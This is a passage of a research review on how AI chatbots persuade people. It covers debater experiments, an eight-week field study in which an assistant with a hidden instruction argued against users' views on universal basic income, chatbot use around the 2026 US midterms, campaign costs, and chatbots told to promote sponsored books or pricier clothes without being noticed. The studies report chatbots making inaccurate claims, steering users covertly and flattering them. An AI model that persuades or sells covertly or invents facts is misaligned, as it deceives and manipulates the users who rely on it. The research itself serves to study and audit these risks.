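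The researchers also compared conditions that had the same total number of claims but different numbers of inaccurate ones, and never found that a larger number of inaccurate claims was associated with more persuasion. In the third experiment, an extra accurate claim was associated with a 0.31-point increase in persuasion, and an extra inaccurate claim with almost no increase. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Argyle (2025) writes that false information persuaded people just as well as true information, which fits some of the experiments but not the third.

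So the mistakes look more like a side effect. A model asked for 25 facts about a narrow question of British policy may soon run out of ones it knows well and fill the gap with claims that merely sound right. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, likens this to bullshit in the formal sense, which means choosing words for how they sound without caring whether they are true.

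Chatbots may also be less accurate when they argue for one side than for the other. Argyle notes that in the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right. Voters who heard equally persuasive chatbots argue for both sides would therefore still have received more misinformation from the one supporting the right.

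### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

If claims explain why some chatbots are more persuasive than others, they may also explain why chatbots are more persuasive than people. In their later study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this second gap by improving the human debaters and restricting the AI.

Forty-three of the elite debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. They then argued about the same issues again, for the same prizes.

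After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Eight hours is a short time to change a style that had won them championships. Longer training might do more, but it could not teach them to type 300 words in under a second.

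The restricted AI had to write at about the debaters' length and speed. It waited an average of 92 seconds before each reply, and its messages averaged 55 words instead of 294. Language models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers corrected the limit every day. If E is the average length they wanted, p the share of the conversations they had already collected, and M the average length so far, the next day's target was

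(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words and the model has averaged 60 halfway through. The target for the second half is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. If the model meets that target, the overall average will be 51.

The restriction removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, and the unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People stayed for about as many turns with either version, so the restriction didn't make them leave early.

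People's ratings of their conversation partner suggest that they mainly missed out on strong arguments and new information. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much, and they rated the AI 7.5 points more human.

### Why claims may not be the cause

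Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasive effect for 13 conditions from the first two studies, some with human persuaders and some with AI. A single line fitted the points with an R² of 0.89, meaning that it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect among the 13 averages. The scale for claims was logarithmic, so each doubling in the number of claims, whether from 3 to 6 or from 20 to 40, goes with the same gain in persuasive effect.

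Claims predicted persuasion just as closely among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone. When the researchers adjusted for claims, the AI's lead over people fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Claims also predicted persuasion better than word count did, so the AI's advantage doesn't seem to come from length alone.

The R² of 0.89 is high partly because it describes averages over hundreds of conversations, which remove most of the differences between individuals. One person may move 30 points after hearing two claims, while another may not move at all after hearing forty, so the number of claims would predict a single person's change of mind far less well.

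The researchers also didn't randomly assign the number of claims. The persuaders who made more claims differed in other ways too. They may have known more about the subject, written more clearly or answered objections better, and any of these could have made them persuasive. The researchers did randomly assign the restriction on the AI, so the restriction caused the drop in persuasion. But it reduced the number of claims, shortened the messages and delayed them, and any of these changes could be responsible.

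One comparison from the same study fits the theory badly. The coached debaters' increase of 1.6 claims per conversation was a 54% rise, which implies that they made between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, explained them better, or did something else that a count of claims leaves out.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Hackenburg and colleagues list three that their data can't tell apart.

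Each claim might add a little to the persuasive effect. Someone who hears that a road charge would cut traffic, and then that it would cut asthma, has two reasons to support it instead of one. The effect was roughly 14 points with 37 claims and 10 points with 12. If every claim added the same amount, the first effect would be about three times the second, so on this account later claims must add much less than earlier ones.

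More claims might also make it likelier that one of them fits. A man who doesn't care about traffic or asthma may change his mind when he hears that the money would pay for his bus. If each claim has a 10% chance of being the one that matters to a given person, the chance that at least one of n claims does is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 27% for 3 claims, 72% for 12 and 98% for 37. Gains that shrink in this way are roughly what the experiments found, although many other explanations would predict the same shape.

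Finally, people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them, because someone who makes 37 arguments seems to know the subject. If this is the main mechanism, adding weak arguments would work nearly as well as finding good ones, and the persuasion would look much less like reasoning.

Researchers could separate the second and third accounts by adding true but irrelevant claims to a chatbot's arguments, which should make them more persuasive only if people are impressed by quantity. The nearest existing evidence comes from a study of belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their earlier experiment with 1,290 people and changed one feature of the chatbot at a time. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points. A version that could not use facts or reasoning, and so relied on stories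 and appeals to feeling, reduced it by only 3.8. Asking for short replies halved their length and cut the claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, but belief still fell by 13.8 points.

That is hard to explain if quantity is what persuades people. Costello and colleagues think the right counterevidence matters more than the amount. But their comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from extra claims. Conspiracy theories may also be a special case, because a believer often relies on a few specific pieces of evidence that a chatbot can rebut, while an opinion on a road charge doesn't depend on evidence in that way.

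In the same study, most people who changed their minds credited the facts and logic, and few mentioned trust in the AI. Telling people in advance that the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. In the Canadian and Polish election experiments, taking facts away also made chatbots much less persuasive. Because researchers assigned these versions at random, the evidence that facts and reasons matter is considerably stronger than the evidence that more of them is always better.

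### Conversation or a single message

If information does most of the work, a chatbot might not need to have a conversation at all. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this in May 2024 with two experiments, one on immigration and one on teachers who bring their political views into the classroom. Each had more than 1,800 American participants. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views in one of four ways:

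- a single general message;
- a single message that drew on the person's background;
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 made its case directly;
- a conversation of six turns in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

Most of these moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The direct conversation was no more persuasive than the general message, and the version that asked questions was often the least persuasive. The researchers estimated that their experiments could have detected a difference of about 1.5 points.

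Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were clearly more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Costello and colleagues found that one message written for a particular believer had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 100%.

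The results may differ because the conversations were different. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, conversations lasted a few minutes at most, and the direct conversation made much the same core arguments as the single message. The conversations in the *Science* experiments lasted nine minutes, which gave the models time to add new claims. Both findings make sense if conversation works mainly by delivering more information. This would also explain why the questioning approach did poorly, since Argyle and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments. However, the experiments also differed in their models, countries and issues, and nobody has compared a conversation with a single message containing as many claims.

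A campaign can send a message to a million people who would never agree to a nine-minute chat, and by these figures the message has roughly two-thirds of the chat's effect.

### Persuasion by evidence, true or false

Stafford thinks these findings are good news because people changed their minds in response to evidence and arguments, as they should, rather than psychological tricks or words that bypass their judgement. Costello and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about conspiracy theorists. On this view, persuasion by a chatbot is about as worrying as persuasion by a book.

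But responding to evidence is useful only if the evidence is true, and people in the debater study could hardly tell whether it was. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up", and found a correlation of only 0.05. Inaccurate and accurate claims were equally associated with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion.

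This doesn't mean people are careless, since a made-up statistic about bus fares looks the same as a real one and participants had no particular reason to look it up. Some may also have had doubts that the question didn't capture, because a claim can be wrong without being a lie. Still, people can't reason their way to a good conclusion from facts they have no way of checking.

Stafford expects the problem to correct itself in the long run, because people will stop trusting chatbots that mislead them. But someone who never discovers that a figure was false has no reason to trust its source less, and the correlation of 0.05 suggests that most people won't discover it during the conversation. Journalists, opponents or friends might point out the mistake later, although they would have to know what the chatbot had said in private.

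Accuracy isn't enough either, because a fact-checker would find no errors in a chatbot that made 37 true claims and practised rational manipulation by holding back other relevant facts. Human campaigners do this too, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that chatbots should be compared with whatever people would otherwise have heard. In their study, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

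Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take well over an hour, about five times as long as the conversation. Another language model could check them much faster, as the fact-checking in these studies shows, but only if the user thinks to ask or the company builds the check into the product.

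## How much chatbots persuade in ordinary use

In the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss politics or conspiracy theories with a chatbot. In ordinary use, people mostly ask chatbots about things like recipes, rashes and spreadsheets, so a company that wanted to change their political views would need its chatbot to bring up politics. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when a chatbot does so to persuade users without telling them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes their field experiment, which ran from June to early October 2026.

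### A hidden instruction for eight weeks

The researchers built their own chatbot service, which worked much like ChatGPT, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences from it. For four weeks, the researchers paid everyone to use the service for tasks such as planning a trip, and people's trust in it rose slightly. They then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

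- 1,422 people got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached;
- 1,106 people, the control group, got the same assistant without the instruction;
- 632 people also got the assistant without the instruction, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

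Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates somewhat to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that has studied UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

The assistant's instructions were to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, and to add one or two sentences for or against UBI "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave UBI out if there was no opening. A supporter of UBI who asked how to pay off a credit card might get ordinary advice, followed by a sentence about what UBI would cost taxpayers. If the assistant mentioned UBI in its closing paragraph and a second model classified the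 mention as forced, the software deleted the paragraph before the user saw it.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Margin of error (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error (pp) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 17 to 25 |

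The overt conversation moved people about as much as chatbots do in laboratory experiments, so these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. The effect of stealth persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero, and was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the direction the assistant argued. The one-point shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month could easily be chance. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks also showed no significant effect, and no clear sign that one was growing.

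The researchers dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of either shift lasted.

### Why the effect was so small

In terms of the influence formula, stealth persuasion failed both because it reached few people and because it barely affected the people it reached.

The average person in the stealth group had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, and the assistant mentioned UBI in about two of them. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter the topic at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news summary and a list of suggested questions about money to the home page. This raised the share to 60%. Without these additions, reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks.

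Some of the mentions also did little arguing. When the assistant was supposed to oppose UBI, it often began by conceding the benefits. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure gives the effect on the people it reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

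One overt conversation was about ten times as effective as the stealth persuasion. If the stealth arguments had reached everybody, their effect would have roughly doubled, assuming the instruction had no effect on people they didn't reach. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of two, and something else must explain the remaining factor of about five.

Forgetting may explain part of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, but a remark about UBI might have been weeks old by the time people took the survey. The estimates are larger for people whose recent messages had given the assistant a chance to make such a remark.

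| Who the estimate covers | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 |
| People the arguments reached | 0.07 |
| People reached who had an opening in the week before the survey | 0.09 |
| People reached who had an opening in the day before the survey | 0.14 |
| People who had one overt conversation, measured straight afterwards | 0.36 |

The third and fourth rows are weaker evidence than the others because people who had recently talked about money or work had chosen to do so and may differ from everyone else. Even if the figures in those rows are accurate, a fresh stealth message had only about two-fifths of the effect of an overt conversation.

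The stealth messages were also much shorter. In a typical conversation where UBI came up, the sentences that named it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. That left room for few facts, and the stealth chatbot wasn't allowed to keep arguing if the user objected. The two models the service used were persuasive in a separate survey experiment, where a single conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

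Velez and colleagues offer further evidence that the messages were weak, but it is too imprecise to add much. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings that person would give the assistant to argue its side. The top third by this prediction went on to have 1.9 conversations in which the assistant did so, compared with 0.8 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. If every such conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the margin of error for groups of this size is roughly ±0.09 SD.

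### Suspicion, labels and warnings

A company could get around the shortage of openings to persuade by having its chatbot raise a subject whether or not it fits. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users can tell at once that such answers are out of place, so this kind of steering probably embarrasses the company more than it persuades users.

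The UBI assistant was far more discreet, but the stealth group was still more likely than the control group to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it was biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). These differences are small, but the drop in willingness to keep using the assistant was about three times as large as the shift in views on UBI.

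People in the stealth group didn't use the assistant significantly less, or say they trusted it less. However, the researchers paid them $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, whereas a company's customers can switch to a competitor whenever they like. On the other hand, the consent form said participants might see persuasive information, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary customers.

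An assistant that argued harder would probably put more people off. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the assistant to bring up UBI and generated new replies using the overt instruction. A reward model trained to predict which replies people like scored the original stealth reply higher in 67% of the pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply also mentioned UBI.

The overt chatbot changed participants' minds even though they rated it 1.55 standard deviations more likely than the neutral one to be trying to persuade them.

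Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make no difference to how much it persuades them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that immigrants without legal status should pay in-state tuition fees. It introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a fellow participant. The conversation moved people's views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the label changed this by 0.00 points immediately afterwards and 0.02 points five weeks later. Chen and colleagues cite several other studies that also found little effect from labels. People may want to know what they are talking to, which is a good reason to require labels even if they don't weaken persuasion.

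Warnings about bias may work better. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, which found that chatbots are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased. They also cite a study by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, which found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. But in the conspiracy experiments, telling people that the chatbot would try to persuade them had no detectable effect. Perhaps people don't mind a chatbot openly trying to change their minds if they trust its facts, but a warning about bias gives them a reason to doubt those facts.

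A company that secretly steers its users is unlikely to warn them, so the warning would have to come from outsiders. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots by repeatedly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. This could work well against a slant that applies to all users, because covert persuasion has to appear in the replies. It would be harder if a chatbot argued in different directions with different users, as the one in the experiment did. Auditors would then need test accounts that had expressed political views. They would also need to run many conversations, because the assistant in the experiment mentioned universal basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations.

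### How often people raise politics themselves

Users give a chatbot an opportunity to persuade them when they ask it about an election. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the most detailed figures on how often users ask about elections. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations from the last full week of September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a newsletter article from Free Systems, used Anthropic's data from the spring.

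| Period in 2026 | What counts | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics or public records as the main subject | About 0.5% |
| 21–27 September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| 21–27 September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| 21–27 September | Anything touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | Over 5% |
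| Election Day | Anything touching on politics | About 10% |

The participants in the UBI experiment had about eight conversations a week. Someone who used a chatbot that often would have about two conversations a year about elections or voting if these made up 0.51% of the total. On the experiment's own service, a similar share of conversations, 0.74%, were about the midterms. Users asked for a recommendation in only about one in 50 of the election conversations in September. Free Systems likewise found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice and nearly half in an explanation.

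These figures support the view that political persuasion by chatbots will be rare, and Velez and colleagues use the September figures to argue for it. But the share of conversations about elections or voting rose about tenfold on Election Day, according to figures Anthropic published a week after their paper. Free Systems compared states that held primaries in May with states that held them later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Any persuasion on Election Day also has little time to wear off before people vote.

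Claude's users may not be typical either. Their most common requests concern business and schoolwork, and many more people use ChatGPT. Usage has also changed since the 2024 US presidential election, but it is hard to say by how much. *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at just over 1% of use in the weeks before that vote, but the figure included use of software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

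Some people rely on a chatbot for the whole ballot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Other chatbots, or the same ones on other days, sometimes recommend a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when a Los Angeles voter asked Claude to help her keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor, it advised her to vote for Karen Bass rather than Nithya Raman. Chatbots were also getting basic facts about voting wrong, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

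A chatbot can influence its users even if the company that makes it has no agenda. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select facts that reinforce the way a user already leans, leaving people more confident without having learned much. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid everyone who had enrolled to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, a hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half got a balanced account. This gives some idea of how much a deliberate slant could change views when the conversation is already on the relevant subject. The slanted version moved views by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one, five times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion about UBI. About 0.10 SD remained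 three weeks later, but after another six weeks the effect was down to 0.03 SD and no longer significant.

A voter who asks a biased chatbot about a candidate is in much the same position as these participants. She expects an honest answer, and the chatbot has several paragraphs in which to mislead her. The comparison isn't exact, since the voter chose her subject while the researchers chose the one in the test, and few people feel as strongly about social media and mental health as they do about their party. But it suggests that the main result, 0.034 SD, is a poor guide to how much a chatbot could influence people who ask it for political advice.

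### What a campaign would have to pay

A political campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has a different problem, because it must first persuade people to talk to one. Chen and colleagues estimated what this would cost. For any method,

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / chance of persuading that person

In one survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of the increase remained a month later. The researchers used this 5-point figure for both methods.

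To find out what a conversation costs, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about the issue. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. With about 5 cents of computing each, a conversation cost $3.68, and so

$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

Offering people a dollar to take part brought the cost down to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site brought it down to $48.

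A view of the video as a YouTube advertisement would cost about 5 cents at the prices campaigns paid in 2024. But people in a survey watch more attentively than people waiting for a music video to start. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which turned the 5 points into 0.05 points:

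$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

The chatbot looks cheaper, at $48 to $74 against $100. But this result depends almost entirely on choosing 1% for the video and assuming that the chatbot would keep all of its effect outside the survey.

| Part of the survey effect that survives in real life | Video advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the video, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $48–74 |
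| 14% for the video, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $343–529 |

The video becomes cheaper than every version of the chatbot once slightly more than 2% of its effect survives, and most of the experts expected far more than that. One reason to treat the two differently is that a person typing replies must be paying attention. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people from the survey site did. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones they used, but not by enough to close a gap between $7 and $48.

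Campaigns would also struggle to reach enough people with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain only 5,500 votes. Campaigns therefore have little reason to replace their advertisements with chatbots for now. They may find it easier to influence the chatbots people already use, by publishing web pages for them to find and repeat. Velez and colleagues mention this as a growing concern and think it could have larger effects than their hidden instruction.

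### Whether it could change an election

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks AI is unlikely to decide elections soon. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, he compares the present worry to the one about Cambridge Analytica, a company said to have swung votes in 2016 with personalised advertisements, a claim that later research largely debunked. He expects chatbots to have little effect because political views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages, and any message has to compete for their attention.

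The UBI experiment supports Simon's point about attention. It gives less support to his point about stubbornness, because one overt conversation moved the same population 21 percentage points against their own views. Simon also argues that people will learn to discount chatbots they dislike, as they do with newspapers. That seems likely when they know a chatbot's slant, but they can't discount a bias they haven't noticed.

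He worries more about trust. If people come to believe that politicians use AI to meddle with elections, they may distrust the results even when there has been hardly any meddling. On this view, exaggerating the power of chatbots is itself a risk to democracy.

Even a small effect can decide a close election. Suppose a company has a million users among the voters of one state and secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a candidate. If this moved votes by 1 percentage point, as stealth persuasion seemed to do for UBI, the candidate would gain 10,000 votes. But overt conversations moved Americans only two or three points between Harris and Trump, about an eighth as far as they moved people on UBI. If stealth persuasion shrinks in the same proportion, the gain is closer to 1,200 votes. That would be too few to change the result of almost any statewide race, although the presidential election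 of 2000 came down to 537 votes in Florida. The company would also have to risk discovery without knowing which race would be that close.

A determined company could do more than the researchers, who changed only the system prompt and deliberately kept it restrained. Post-training could make a model better at finding and using openings, but the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from conversations devoted to an argument, and nobody has tested how much training would add to the effect of one or two sentences. A company could also give its chatbot a general lean to the left or right instead of a single cause. That would create many more openings, since far more conversations touch on politics broadly than on any one policy, but it would also give auditors more chances to notice.

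As people use chatbots more, the experiment becomes a less reliable guide to the future. Its participants had used the service for only four weeks before the persuasion began, while many people will soon have relied on the same chatbot for years. Stealth persuasion had a somewhat larger effect on participants who already trusted the service (0.06 SD) than on those who didn't (0.02 SD), although the difference could be due to chance.

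Voters are probably most exposed to chatbots' influence in contests that get little attention. Anthropic found that most people who asked Claude about the 2026 midterms wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for races with little news coverage. In laboratory experiments, chatbots also moved people much further on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs than on the choice between Harris and Trump. A voter who gets a slanted answer about the candidates for county judge may hear nothing else about them, whereas she will hear plenty to contradict a slanted answer about a presidential candidate.

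## Chatbots and recommender systems compared

Most experiments test either a feed or a chatbot, so a difference between their results may come from the topic, the participants or the year. A few researchers have given everyone the same task and varied the tool, but they compared chatbots with search engines rather than social media feeds. Search engines resemble feeds in that they select and order things other people have written.

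### Shopping with a search box or a chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search engine, while others told a chatbot what they liked and picked from its suggestions. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

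| Tool | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without getting noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

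The detection score measures what share of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be chance, so the conversational format made little or no difference by itself. The instruction to persuade is what mattered. The chatbot nearly tripled the choice of sponsored books, but this main result compares a chatbot told to persuade with a tool that only changed the order of a list. A shop could also have a language model rewrite the descriptions on its search page, and nobody has tested whether people would resist the same words there.

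The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot had added warnings about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the link may not be causal. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias. The labels and warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant.

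The stakes were low, however. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, more than 60% of people took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who care so little about a choice are probably easy to steer. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, which real customers can do. But people who had talked to a promotional chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had made them genuinely interested.

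In a smaller experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change, so overspending cost them money. People who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than people who used ordinary search. The increase was largest, at over €1 on average, for a version of ChatGPT instructed to push more expensive items. The clothes had no better customer ratings. Chatbot users didn't notice the steering, even though they trusted the chatbots less than search users trusted search.

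Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending without being instructed to. Zac and Gal think this happened because the chatbots favour established brands, while Amazon's own search favours best sellers. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about 66 people.

### Looking up a disputed topic

The best-known comparison on political subjects is an older study, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024). In it, 115 Americans researched universal health care, student debt or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", and then wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search page and others a conversational system built on GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced collection of articles.

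The researchers subtracted the share of each person's queries that sought opposing arguments from the share that sought supporting ones. The difference was about 1% with conventional search and 15% to 16% with conversational search, where people typed requests such as "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities". But the two groups' essays were equally one-sided, and neither group's opinions changed significantly. The only sign of polarisation came afterwards, when everyone read one article from each side and the people who had used conversational search favoured the article they agreed with more strongly than the conventional search users did.

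Search users may have been selective at a different stage. Of the articles they opened that took a side, 58% supported their existing view. Conversational users spent 60% of their reading time, excluding time on neutral answers, on answers that supported theirs. These measures aren't equivalent, but they suggest that both groups looked for agreement, search users through what they clicked and conversational users through what they asked.

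In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased GPT-4 towards or against the user's own view. The version that agreed with users made their queries more one-sided, raising the gap between supporting and opposing queries to 43%. With the version that disagreed, the gap was 12%, about the same as with a neutral version, so disagreement did little to balance the queries.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. The nearest later comparison is a 2025 study by Luettgau and others, cited in *DeliberationBench* (Kroner Dale, Hewitt and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). According to the study's title, conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

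### Four effects side by side

This table gives the main result for each kind of political influence. The feed results come from Gauthier and colleagues and Stray and colleagues, and both chatbot results come from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

| Influence | What it changed | Length of treatment | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on X's ranked feed | Views on policy and current events | 7 weeks | 0.12 |
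| Re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility | Affective polarisation | Up to 6 months | 0.027 |
| Overt conversation | Views on universal basic income (UBI) | One conversation | 0.36 |
| Stealth persuasion | Views on UBI | 8 weeks | 0.034 |

Only the two chatbot rows are directly comparable, because they come from the same experiment and concern the same issue, so the table does not support a ranking with overt conversation at the top. Even between those two rows, the ratio depends on participants' initial views. Overt conversation was about four times as effective as stealth persuasion among people who had opposed UBI (0.22 against 0.057 SD) and about 19 times as effective among people who had supported it (0.42 against 0.022 SD).

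The feed experiments measured different outcomes. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, whereas many have disliked the other party for years. Switching on X's algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, so on that measure the first row would come below the second. The participants also differed. Those in the first row had all chosen to see posts in date order before the experiment, and those in the second used social media on a computer.

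The amount of exposure and the timing differ even more. People in the overt conversation spent a few minutes discussing only UBI and answered questions about it straight afterwards. People on X spent seven weeks scrolling through posts on many subjects. If the effect of the overt conversation faded as the effects of other chatbot conversations have, to about 40% of its original size after a month, it would be 0.14 SD, close to the effect of X's feed. But none of the four figures measures how much of the effect lasted after the treatment ended.

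X's feed moved the average view towards conservative positions, while the UBI chatbots argued against each person's existing view and so pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. If a population were split evenly between supporters and opponents, equal shifts would leave the average unchanged and bring the two groups' views closer together. A small shift in the same direction across the electorate can therefore matter more in an election than larger shifts that cancel out.

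### Reach, authorship and control

Feeds reach far more people with political material than chatbots do. Half of American adults get news from social media at least sometimes, according to figures that Gauthier and colleagues cite. Chatbots also have huge audiences, but how often they have a chance to persuade depends on the subject. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration, while 4.5% were about everyday money and work. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however widely they use AI.

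Chatbots have many more chances to steer people's shopping than their politics. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research products. A shopper who asks which vacuum cleaner to buy has raised the subject herself and wants a recommendation. Commercial steering may therefore become common well before political steering does, although getting a shopper to overpay slightly does much less harm than changing the result of an election.

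People write the posts in a feed and other users reply to them, so someone who reads a misleading claim on X may also see a reply disputing it. A chatbot's answer usually comes without replies from other people, so the user has to think of any objections.

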